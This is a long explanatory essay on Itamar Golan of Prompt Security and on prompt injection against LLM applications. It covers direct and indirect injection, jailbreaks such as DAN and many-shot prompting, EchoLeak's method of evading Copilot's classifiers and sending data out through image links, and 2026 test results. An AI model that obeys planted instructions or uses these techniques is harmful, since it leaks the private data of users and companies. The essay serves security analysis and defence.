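# Itamar Golan on prompt injection as a security risk of large language models

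## Who Itamar Golan is and what prompt injection means

Itamar Golan is the co-founder and chief executive of Prompt Security, an Israeli company that sells protection for software built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind ChatGPT and similar products. He argues that any application built on an LLM is open to a new family of attacks, and that companies should defend against them by inspecting the model's inputs and outputs while people are using the application. The attack he names most often is prompt injection, which is text that makes an LLM application follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. He usually mentions it alongside other dangers, such as employees pasting company secrets into chatbots. The stronger claim, that prompt injection is the top threat to these applications, appears in unsigned posts on his company's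 website.

### From Orca Security to SentinelOne

Golan came to security from data science. In *"Hello, World!" We're Prompt Security, the Singular Platform for GenAI Security*, the post that launched his company, Golan (2024) recounts writing a thesis around 2017 on transformers, the neural-network design used in today's LLMs. He served in the Israeli military, worked at the security firm Check Point, and then moved to Orca Security, where he met Lior Drihem. There they used GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models, to build a feature that wrote out the steps for fixing each security alert, so customers could resolve alerts faster.

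The company grew out of that feature. Golan writes that working on it "made it even clearer" that applications with GPT-like abilities would be vulnerable to new attacks. The feature used AI to do security work, and his accounts of it include no attack on it. He inferred the risk from having just built one of these applications and seeing how it might go wrong. He and Drihem then spoke to dozens of AI and security practitioners to find out whether others saw the same problem, and founded Prompt Security in August 2023.

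The company grew quickly. It raised $23 million over two rounds and had a staff of 50, according to VentureBeat's interview *Prompt Security's Itamar Golan on why generative AI security requires...*. On August 5, 2025, Golan (2025) announced its sale to SentinelOne, a larger American security company, in *Prompt Security + SentinelOne*. The exact price doesn't seem to be public. Calcalist, an Israeli business paper, reported about $250 million and noted that both companies declined to comment. VentureBeat also estimates $250 million, while Globes gives a higher figure in its headline, *SentinelOne to buy Israeli startup Prompt Security for $300m*.

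Golan appears to have stayed in charge of Prompt Security. SC Media's contributor biography, *Itamar Golan*, lists him as chief executive and co-founder of "Prompt Security (a SentinelOne company)", and his podcast's page, which has episodes up to March 31, 2026, gives him the same titles. He told VentureBeat after the sale that his work was now to extend AI security across SentinelOne's whole platform, which already covers laptops, user identities and cloud systems.

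Outside his own company, Golan is best known for his work on the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, and this list ranks the most critical vulnerabilities in applications that use LLMs. Prompt injection ranks first in the 2025 edition. Accounts of how much Golan contributed to the list vary. In its launch press release, Prompt Security (2024) put him on the list's "core team". In *Founders in Focus*, an interview with the investment arm of the software company Okta, he said that "we played a key role in compiling" it. According to the most specific account, Prompt Security's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2024), he worked with other contributors to assess and refine the wording of various vulnerabilities and helped decide which wording went forward.

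All of these descriptions come from Golan or his company, though none is implausible. According to the same post, more than five hundred experts led the wider OWASP project, so the ranking is hardly his opinion alone. But Golan helped draft the list, so it isn't independent evidence when his company quotes it in support of its product.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection works because of how an LLM application combines text before sending it to the model. The developer writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as "you are a helpful assistant" and often rules about what to do and what to keep private. When a user types a message, the application joins it to the system prompt, adds any documents it has fetched, and sends everything to the model. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the AI security company Pillar Security and a contributor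 to OWASP, explained the problem at a 2026 conference, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). The model processes all of this text as a single sequence of tokens (the fragments into which it splits text), and no reliable mechanism enforces a difference in authority between the developer's instructions, the user's message and the fetched documents.

Input is easier to check in older software, where a web form that expects a date can reject anything else. An LLM application accepts open-ended language by design, including instructions. The programmer Simon Willison, in his series *Prompt injection*, therefore describes prompt injection as a class of vulnerability in software built on top of LLMs. The attacker exploits the way an application mixes trusted and untrusted text.

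Suppose an online furniture shop puts a support assistant on its website. In the system prompt, the shop instructs it to help customers with their own orders and to keep other people's details private. The assistant can look up orders, read old support tickets, fetch product reviews and change a delivery address. Because it can take actions as well as write replies, it counts as an agent.

A customer types that the rules above were only for testing, that the assistant is now talking to staff, and that it should show the last ten complaints about late sofas. If the assistant replies with names and addresses, the customer is the attacker and has carried out a direct prompt injection. This harms the ten people whose complaints leaked and the shop, which now has to tell them. The shop also made the leak possible by giving a public chat window access to everybody's tickets. Golan told VentureBeat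 that an incident of this kind "crystallized everything" for him. A curious user with no technical skill had talked a company's support agent into revealing other customers' tickets.

Suppose an honest customer asks the assistant whether reviewers found a certain bed hard to put together. Somebody has posted a review that ends with an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to change the delivery address on the reader's open order. When the assistant fetches the review to answer the question, it also follows the hidden instruction, and the bed goes to a stranger's flat. This is indirect prompt injection. The attacker never opened the chat window, and the victim is the customer, who has no reason to suspect anything until the bed fails to arrive. Microsoft (2025) makes the same distinction. In direct injection the user is the attacker, while in indirect injection an outsider plants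 instructions in an exchange between the model and a victim. Prompt Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection* also describes the person using the tool as the victim.

A third visitor asks the furniture assistant how to make a toxic gas. The shop's system prompt doesn't cover such requests. If the assistant refuses, it does so because the model's developer trained it to, and a visitor who gets an answer anyway has performed a jailbreak. Prompt Security's *Jailbreak* describes two ways of doing it. The early "DAN" prompts (for "Do Anything Now") told the model to play a version of itself that had no rules. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the model's input with a long run of made-up dialogue that gradually makes it less likely to refuse. The attacker is again the user, but this attack leaves the shop's orders and customer records untouched. It endangers people who may be exposed to the gas, while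 the shop is embarrassed by a screenshot of the answer.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections can overlap. The programming site Real Python distinguishes them by target, with jailbreaks aimed at the model's safety training and injections at the instructions of a more trusted party, but notes that planted text can use jailbreak phrasing too. The fake review could open with a DAN-style preamble to make its instruction more likely to work.

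### How Golan and his company use the terms

Golan tends to list prompt injection and jailbreaks separately. In the Okta interview, he named "prompt injections, jailbreaks, adversarial attacks" as separate items in a longer list of vulnerabilities. His company's launch press release is less consistent. It treats them as two threats in the main text but puts them under one heading, "Jailbreaks/Prompt Injection", in an annex on the main risks.

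Prompt Security's *Prompt Injection* currently defines jailbreaking as a category of prompt injection that aims to defeat safety training. This follows OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt injection, which, as Real Python points out, also treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. *Jailbreaking LLMs*, from Prompt Security's parent company SentinelOne, adds to the confusion by calling prompt injection "the technical foundation of jailbreaking", which makes jailbreaking a result of prompt injection rather than a type of it.

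Prompt Security also names visual injection, where the instruction sits inside an image, and agentic injection, where the attacker wants an action such as a payment rather than just a bad reply. Both can be direct or indirect, because visual injection is defined by the instruction's format and agentic injection by the attacker's goal. The company says an agentic injection can arrive by any route. Its *Prompt Injection 101* (2024) adds tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in the description of a tool that an agent might call. The company treats this as a descendant of indirect injection, which seems right, since the user does nothing wrong in either case.

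Fogel (2025) argues in *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks* that the distinction between jailbreaks and indirect injection matters in practice, because a safeguard built to catch one may completely miss the other. In the furniture shop example, a request for toxic gas looks harmful, whereas a sentence about changing a delivery address looks like ordinary business, and the only thing wrong with it is who wrote it. A success rate against "prompt injection" therefore means little until the seller explains which attacks were tested. Similarly, Golan's support-agent story is evidence about direct injection, not about planted web pages or emails.

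### What he has put on record

Golan has made few extended arguments about prompt injection under his own name, although his company became known for defending against it. His launch post and his post on the sale each mention the attack briefly. The interview in Pulse 2.0's *Prompt Security* repeats whole paragraphs of the launch post almost word for word, so the two are effectively one statement. The Okta interview is more informative, but Okta was an investor in the company. VentureBeat's interview is the fullest and the only one of the three to describe an incident in detail, but it doesn't name the affected company, so the story is hard to check. Press releases also quote him. In SentinelOne's announcement of the purchase, for example, he said the risks of generative AI were "rapidly shifting from theoretical to operational".

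The episodes listed on the page for Prompt Security's podcast, *PromptCast*, run from July 2024 to March 2026 and cover subjects from AI trading to marketing, but no title mentions prompt injection. Some guests had ties to the business. Danny Portman of Zeta Global had praised the product in the launch press release, and Aubrey King works for F5, another investor, as well as for OWASP. Sander Schulhoff, who runs the teaching site Learn Prompting, also appeared, and in one seven-minute episode Golan reviewed his own predictions for 2024. According to SC Media's biography, Golan is also a keynote speaker with tens of thousands of followers on social media, and his company directs readers to LinkedIn for his demonstrations of new tools. Such talks and short posts reach many people, but they are a poor source of definitions or of claims precise enough to test.

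Most of the technical argument associated with Golan therefore comes from posts signed "Prompt Security Team", which shouldn't be read as his own words. The company revised several of them in August 2026, a year after the sale. The posts are also inconsistent. In its glossary, Prompt Security maintains that a properly built, multi-layered defence "can reliably block prompt injection attempts", including new ones. In *Prompt Injection 101*, it concedes that nobody will ever fully solve the problem and that the realistic aim is to make attacks harder and more costly. The two claims are just about compatible, since "reliably" needn't mean perfectly, but a buyer who read only the glossary would expect much more of the product than one who read only the other post. Golan himself sounded fairly confident when he told Okta that the company inspects all the traffic to make sure that "no prompt injections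 are being performed".

Golan earns his living from the defence he recommends, and he has been open about his commercial aims. In the launch post he wrote that he had become confident AI security would be "one of the largest markets we've ever witnessed". He told VentureBeat that he refused from the first day to present the company as "just" protection against prompt injection or data leaks, because he saw that as a dead end, and that he wanted to build a product category with its own budget. His commercial interest therefore lies in companies believing that AI brings many dangers at once and that the answer is a product that monitors traffic for all of them, more than in prompt injection being the worst danger.

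This is a good reason to check what Golan says, but not to dismiss it. People sometimes start companies to deal with a danger they already believe in, and Golan says he did so. Microsoft, Willison and Fogel all describe the attack in much the same way, so its existence doesn't depend on his word, though Microsoft and Fogel's employer also have products to sell. His incentives matter much more for questions of how often these attacks do real damage and what share of them a filter stops.

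## Why Golan ranks prompt injection so high

Across interviews and blog posts, Golan gives three reasons for ranking prompt injection so high. First, anyone who can write a sentence can attack an LLM application, even without technical skill. Second, companies' existing security tools don't detect these attacks. Third, the damage grows as companies connect their applications to more data and let them take more actions.

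### The support-agent leak

All three premises appear in the story Golan told VentureBeat about the most serious incident he had come across while building Prompt Security. A large company in a highly regulated industry had launched a customer support agent. Golan said the company had "everything the security textbooks recommend". It ran a web application firewall, which blocks web requests that look like known attacks, and software that checks cloud systems for unsafe settings. It built security checks into the early stages of development and regularly ran red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points.

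Within weeks of the launch, a user with no technical background found a sequence of ordinary messages that made the agent reveal information from other customers' support tickets and the company's internal summaries of their cases. The user wrote no code and exploited no software bug. Golan called this person "a curious user with time and creativity" and said the conversation had exposed some of the most sensitive customer data the company held.

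He concluded from it that AI "democratizes" risk, because people who never had the skills to break into a system now can, and they find weaknesses faster and do more damage once they're in. Prompt Security sped up its work on protecting customer-facing applications, detecting injections and stopping one customer's data from reaching another. Its sales pitch to security chiefs had covered only their employees' use of AI, but the company now also warned them about the AI products they were offering to the public.

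The story is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, because Golan doesn't name the company, give a date, say how many tickets were exposed or explain how the leak was discovered. He was also selling a remedy for this problem, and he says the incident "validated our original approach". Even if every detail is right, VentureBeat had asked him for the worst case he knew of, so the story doesn't show how often such leaks happen.

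### How well the premises hold up

The claim that ordinary language is enough has good support. Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* makes the same point, that an attacker may need only some creative wording and no knowledge of code. Willison describes an example from May 2025, in which the researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner attacked an AI agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They posted a message on a public project, spelling mistake included, complaining that the project's author deserved more recognition. It asked for a new section about the author, including a list of every other project they were working on. When the user told the agent to look at the project's messages, it followed the request and published the names of the user's private projects.

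Attacking a better-defended product takes more skill. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, required specialists who knew how to get past several separate safeguards. So the premise is true of the loosely guarded chatbot in Golan's story, but much less true of a product whose maker has already blocked the obvious tricks.

Older tools such as web application firewalls miss these attacks because a polite request to summarise last week's complaints looks like any other customer's message. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, compares the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers learned to prevent that with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database doesn't run the text as a command, but LLMs have no equivalent. Steve Wilson, who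 founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that when the list began, people thought they could largely prevent prompt injection by being careful, as they had with SQL injection. He now considers it unavoidable.

Still, Golan's own example supports this premise less well than it seems to. Red teaming is a conventional practice, and a red team that spent an afternoon chatting to the support agent might well have found what a curious customer found. Golan concedes that the company hadn't fully considered that an attacker could reach the agent, so it seems to have had good tools but applied them in the wrong place. Limiting which tickets the agent could open, also a conventional measure, would have contained the leak too.

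The premise about growing damage looks the best supported of the three. Golan told Okta that generative AI's security problems would become more pressing as applications were tied more closely to a company's internal data. Fogel, the OWASP contributor, also warned in 2026 that injection had become more dangerous as agents gained tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Pete Pickerill, co-founder of the database company Liquibase, told ReversingLabs that a manipulated agent can do real harm, beyond the embarrassment that a manipulated chatbot can cause its owner.

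Willison offers a more exact version, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". A system is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The GitHub agent had all three. OpenAI seems to have reasoned similarly in June 2025, when it gave its coding agent Codex internet access but left the feature off by default. Its documentation listed prompt injection among the risks and gave an example in which a planted bug report gets the agent to send a programmer's latest work to an outside server.

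How much this matters in practice depends on how many companies have given their applications such powers. Prompt Security (2025) cited a survey by the research firm Gartner in which only 17 percent of enterprises had adopted agents, and expected that to change during 2026. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that by 2026 agents had become the norm among LLM applications. The survey counted enterprises, while London was describing applications, and both Prompt Security and Keeper sell security software. Low adoption in 2025 would help explain why so few dramatic injection cases had surfaced by then.

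### The company's list of eight incidents

Golan's support-agent story can't be checked, so the company's public examples matter more as evidence. Prompt Security says prospective customers often ask whether AI has caused any actual incidents. Its *8 Real World Incidents Related to AI* (2024), which has no named author, shows that it has, but most of the incidents listed have nothing to do with prompt injection.

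Two of the eight incidents arose from employees' use of ChatGPT. Samsung staff pasted confidential code and documents into it, and Amazon warned its staff against doing the same after noticing ChatGPT answers that resembled internal material. In two more, a chatbot went wrong. Google's Bard, with no attacker involved, made a factual error about a space telescope in a demonstration, after which Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value, the largest loss of the eight incidents. Snapchat's My AI gave users worrying replies, according to the list, but the linked news story is about the bot posting to its own feed, which Snap attributed to a glitch.

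The Air Canada case is also a malfunction, although the list presents it as an attack. Prompt Security writes that a customer "reportedly manipulated" the airline's chatbot into granting too large a refund, and that the airline overpaid. The customer, Jake Moffatt, didn't trick the chatbot. According to the February 2024 ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, it told him after his grandmother died that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and it refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Prompt Security last updated its post in August 2026 and didn't correct the error.

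That leaves three candidates. A user got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to offer him a $76,000 Tahoe for $1. This was a direct injection, since he replaced the dealer's instructions with his own. The dealership didn't honour the offer, so the harm was mostly embarrassment. Researchers showed they could trick the AI features of Slack, the workplace messaging service, into leaking data from private channels. This indirect injection was potentially serious, but it was only a demonstration.

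The incident at the delivery firm DPD is harder to classify. A customer got its chatbot to tell jokes and criticise the company, and DPD switched part of it off. Safety training doesn't forbid jokes about a delivery firm, so this was a jailbreak only in the loosest sense. It was a mild direct injection if the customer's messages overrode DPD's instructions, but neither a jailbreak nor an injection if those instructions never covered the subject.

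So the list contains two clear injections, one doubtful case, five incidents of other kinds and no clear jailbreak. Its title describes them only as incidents "related to AI". The list is decent evidence that companies can get into trouble with AI in many ways, but it gives little support to the idea that prompt injection is the worst of them.

### The forecast of a painful attack

Golan made a more testable claim under his own name in December 2023. In *5 Predictions on AI & Security for 2024* (Golan, 2023), he wrote that he expected "a malicious prompt injection leading to painful consequences" to happen soon, with attackers running their own code, gaining higher privileges or reaching the critical data of "a massive enterprise". He asked readers to take his predictions with some cynicism. This one requires a hostile attacker, a very large victim and real damage, and the post's title suggests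 a deadline of the end of 2024.

EchoLeak came close in some respects. This flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's own emails and documents. Willison explains that researchers at Aim Labs exploited it by sending an email with instructions that appeared to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which got them past the classifiers Microsoft used to catch injections. The researchers filled the email with passages on likely topics, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, so that Copilot would fetch it when an employee asked an innocent question.

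The instructions told Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the web address of an image. Copilot normally blocked images from outside addresses, but the researchers found a less common way of writing an image link that it failed to filter, and a Microsoft Teams address that would forward the image request to a server they chose. The information would leave the company as part of that request, without anyone clicking a link.

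Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June. The product and the kind of access closely match Golan's forecast, and EchoLeak proves that the attack he feared was possible against a product that large enterprises use. But it doesn't fulfil his prediction, because Microsoft learned of the flaw after 2024 had ended and Willison's account includes no hostile attacker or stolen data.

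The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a massive victim and painful consequences. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's own report. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool, which let the attackers learn about his colleagues. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for work, and sent him a coding test containing malware. On October 20 they used the compromised computer "together with an internal AI tool" to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers and began emptying the exchange's wallets.

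The published accounts don't support counting this as prompt injection, although an AI tool was involved. In a statement quoted by Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, Binance mentions "compromised internal AI tooling" but doesn't say how the attackers compromised it. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, says the attack was new because the victim had AI for the attackers to use. He describes every other step as conventional. None of these reports mentions injected instructions. Someone in control of an engineer's computer may have been able to use the tool as the engineer did, without prompt injection. The case does fit Golan's premise about reach, since an internal tool apparently helped the attackers get from one computer to two more.

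Golan's own support-agent story may be the closest match to his forecast, since it involves a large company and unauthorised access to sensitive data. But he describes the user as curious, not malicious, and the story is undated, so it is unclear whether the incident happened before or after his prediction. Companies also have good reasons to keep such incidents quiet, so the forecast could have come true without the public knowing.

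### Whether prompt injection is the central risk

OWASP's latest ranking is the best available test of how prompt injection compares with other dangers. The third version of its list came out on August 4, 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners again voted prompt injection into first place. For the first time, OWASP also compared the vote with recorded incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers to sort the 6,639 that contained enough detail. Prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on the incident data alone.

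Prompt injection stayed first because of how the ranking was weighted. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. The project's leaders said that the list is meant to express a consensus, and that one noisy year of data shouldn't overrule hundreds of practitioners. The incidents still counted enough to move entries that ranked very differently in the vote and the incident record. Misinformation, which covers confident wrong answers that people or software then act on, rose from ninth to seventh because it came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record.

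OWASP attributes the low count for injection to a "defense effect". In its view, companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few clean examples reach a public database, and the count understates the danger. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had easier ways in and rarely bothered with injection. Comparing well-defended applications with neglected ones would help distinguish the two explanations. If OWASP is right, the neglected ones should be suffering many injections. OWASP's explanation is also in slight tension with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them.

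The count may also miss some prompt injections, which would support Golan's ranking. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in widely used software, so a leak from one company's private support agent might never appear in them. An injection that exposes customer records might also be classified as "sensitive information disclosure", which is second on the list, because the exposed records are easier to see than the injected text.

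Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place in the previous edition to third, means giving an LLM application more functions, permissions or freedom to act than it needs. In the announcement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on this entry. Excessive agency often works together with prompt injection. The injection fools the agent, and excessive agency determines what the fooled agent can do. But an agent with too much power can also cause damage by mistake, without being attacked. The data don't support calling prompt injection "central" if that means the most common source of recorded harm. The word better describes its role in deliberate attacks on agents that read outside text, where injection lets the attacker turn the agent's own powers against its owner.

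Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, questions the emphasis on agency. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs freedom to act if it's going to find and repair its own weaknesses, so restricting it could leave it less secure. His argument is about the remedy, and is compatible with the view that a fooled agent with more power can do more harm.

Golan is less focused on injection than his company's reputation would suggest. His remark about the "dead end" of selling only injection or leakage protection concerned business strategy, but he also told VentureBeat that focusing solely on injection "was never enough" for customers who wanted to adopt AI safely. Two of their other concerns had little to do with an attacker's instructions. For many of them, he said, the turning point was finding out how many unapproved AI tools their employees were already using. They also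 valued software that removed sensitive information from prompts before it reached an outside model.

His later predictions support the same conclusion. *Prompt Security's AI & Security Predictions for 2025* (Golan, 2024) discusses AI-powered malware and calls the security of AI systems a critical concern, but doesn't name prompt injection. The company's forecasts for 2026 don't name it either, though they have a section on data poisoning, the corruption of the material a model learns from. Golan's only quote there is about attackers using AI to automate break-ins. The post illustrates this with a case from late 2025, in which a state-backed group manipulated Anthropic's Claude Code into carrying out much of an espionage campaign. The attackers were using the model themselves, so the case is closer to a jailbreak than to an injection against the victims' own applications. Perhaps Golan thought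 prompt injection too familiar by then to count as a prediction, but he would probably have mentioned it if he had considered it the leading danger of the year ahead.

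## Whether the model itself can be made safe

Golan recommends protection outside the model. He told VentureBeat that his company needed to cover every point at which an organisation uses AI and "do it all at runtime". He doesn't appear to have said publicly that a better model couldn't solve prompt injection, but his recommendation depends on some version of that claim. If the next model could reliably ignore injected instructions, companies would have little reason to buy outside software to catch them.

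Even a fairly weak version of the claim that models can't be made safe may be enough to justify outside security software. In his predictions for 2024, Golan expected organisations to use several LLMs, sometimes inside one application, choosing among them on quality, cost and speed. He drew no security lesson from this, but it follows that a very resistant model doesn't protect an application that also sends work to a cheaper, less resistant one, whereas outside software can monitor both.

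### One channel for instructions and data

The model receives the furniture shop's rules, the customer's question and the fetched review as one sequence of tokens, with markers that label each part as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. It uses the whole sequence to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds that token and repeats. If the result is a request to change a delivery address, the application changes the address.

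The markers are also tokens, and they affect the model because its developer trained it on many examples in which the right response follows the system prompt and ignores commands in fetched documents. An application can strip fake markers out of a review before the model reads it. But an attacker can still write a review that sounds like the shop's own instructions, and training makes it likely, not certain, that the model will treat it as a review.

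Other kinds of computing separate instructions from data more firmly. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in his December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Some ARM processors tag memory with its purpose and enforce the separation. Inside an LLM, he says, there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or highlight which part is data, but he thinks they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

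Researchers quoted by Willison (2026) add that the boundaries between roles are continuous. They worry that innocuous-looking text could gradually shift the model's state without containing an obvious command. The researchers expect defenders to keep blocking new attacks one by one unless LLMs gain "genuine role perception".

SentinelOne, which owns Golan's company, overstates this argument when it writes that an LLM can't distinguish legitimate content from poisoned instructions, "so it obeys both". Models do distinguish between them, but imperfectly. If they couldn't, almost every injection would work, but in most published tests of recent models the large majority fail.

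### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Suppose an older web shop looks up orders by surname, and its program pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by a condition that is always true may get everybody's orders. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a blank where the surname belongs. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blank, so it searches for the visitor's entire input as a surname and finds no match.

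An LLM has no stage that fixes what it will do before it reads the data. It also has to interpret the data to be useful. A database can store a surname without understanding it, but the shop's assistant can't report whether reviewers struggled with the bed without interpreting what they wrote. Sometimes an LLM should even act on fetched text, such as when a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a manual. Whether a sentence counts as an instruction can therefore depend on what the user wanted, so a rule based on where the sentence came from can't settle every case.

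IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* calls parameterisation "difficult if not impossible" in many generative AI systems, but describes a partial equivalent from the University of California, Berkeley, called structured queries. A front end puts the system prompt and the user's data into separate formats, and developers train the model to follow them. The front end is ordinary software, so it can enforce the formats strictly. Training makes the model more likely to follow them, but doesn't provide the guarantee that a database does.

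David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker gets a program with high privileges to use them on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls LLMs "inherently confusable". He suggests that an LLM may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also points out that SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, and that programmers adopted safer defaults only after years of breaches. This precedent is discouraging because prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, has no proper remedy.

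### How strong the word "unsolvable" is

People who call prompt injection unsolvable could mean that nobody has solved it yet, that nobody can solve it with LLMs as currently designed, or that no useful AI system could ever be immune. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

Hardly anyone disputes that the problem is unsolved today. Fogel called it an unsolved architectural problem in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's web browser and its built-in agent, calls it "an open challenge for agent security". Anthropic holds that robustness is improving but the problem is far from solved, especially for agents that act in the world. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, also treats defence against injection as ongoing work. SecurityWeek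 reports that Zenity's researchers hijacked ChatGPT Atlas and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome.

The claim about current designs is plausible, though its supporters state it with varying confidence. David C of the NCSC writes that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever totally mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection, but later in the same post he writes that the risk "can't be mitigated". OpenAI considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly takes the firmest position, describing injection as a structural property of language models and not "a bug a future model will lack". OpenAI's admission deserves some weight because it concerns a product the company wants people to use, and the NCSC's view does too because the NCSC has no product to sell.

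Some of this language is stronger than the shared channel justifies. The shared channel explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore an injected instruction, but it doesn't set a minimum failure rate. Training could make successful attacks extremely rare, even if nobody could prove that the next attack would fail.

A model that ignored all fetched text would be immune to prompt injection but useless, and nobody quoted here proves that a useful model can't be immune. A future design might carry each token's origin in a separate label that no text could forge. The model would still have to judge when the user wants it to act on something it has fetched. Scams work because even people who know who is speaking to them get such judgements wrong every day, so perfect immunity is unlikely.

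Golan's recommendation requires only that models stay fallible for as long as a company expects to use the software it is buying, and that they fail often enough to matter.

### What the 2026 tests found

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish injection results in their system cards, which report how a new model did in testing. The table gives figures from cards published between February and August 2026, as reported by VentureBeat, the company blog Digital Applied (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. "Safeguards" are extra protections that Anthropic adds to the model.

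| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | Up to 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding | 200 | 0% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent | Rate per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them | VentureBeat |
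| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection | Rate per attempt | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | Rate per attempt | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |

Readers can't rank the models from this table, because the tests differ in their settings and attackers. Opus 4.6 had a 0 percent rate of successful attacks in its coding test, while Digital Applied reports 2.09 percent for the later Opus 4.8 against adaptive attacks on coding, in which the attacker adjusts to the model's responses. A harder test is a more likely explanation than a weaker model. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 is even harder to compare. According to VentureBeat, it covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and it gave a robustness score, whereas Anthropic gives a rate of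 successful attacks.

Comparisons within a single test are more informative, and they show progress. On Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7 percent of the time against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5 percent against Opus 4.8 and 5.9 percent against Mythos Preview, which was not on sale at the time. In June, Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a benchmark run by an outside company, Gray Swan. Outside testing matters because most of the other figures come from companies testing their own products.

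More reasoning doesn't necessarily protect a model from prompt injection. With safeguards on, prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 0.5 percent of browser attempts when it reasoned before acting, and in none of the 129 test environments when reasoning was turned off.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results are the most relevant to the furniture shop's two attackers. OpenAI generated direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find injections, and these attacks almost never worked. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages, files or tool responses worked roughly 75 times as often. The model therefore resists a pushy customer much better than a planted review, although the two sets of attacks may not have been equally difficult. Both companies have since published system cards for newer models, OpenAI in September (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026) and Anthropic in November (discussed in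 Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Why a low rate can still be too high

An attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts if *p* were 0.5 percent, and after about 18 if it were 3.77 percent.

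Real attempts aren't independent, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. At a success rate of 17.8 percent per attempt, the formula predicts a 98 percent chance of at least one success within 20 attempts, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6 percent. Attacks probably succeed early in some situations and fail every time in others. The formula therefore overstates how much an attacker gains by trying repeatedly in one setting. But an average can also hide a single attack that works nearly every time, and an attacker who finds it has no reason to use any other.

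The danger also depends on how much hostile text an agent reads. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages don't give the probability of a breach in actual use. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 emails and web pages a day, one in 10,000 of them contains an injection, and 0.5 percent of injections work. Its owner should expect one successful attack in about five and a half years, which many people would accept. A company that runs 10,000 of these agents should expect five a day. Some would do no harm, but if the agents can send money or customer records, the company can't ignore a 0.5 percent success rate.

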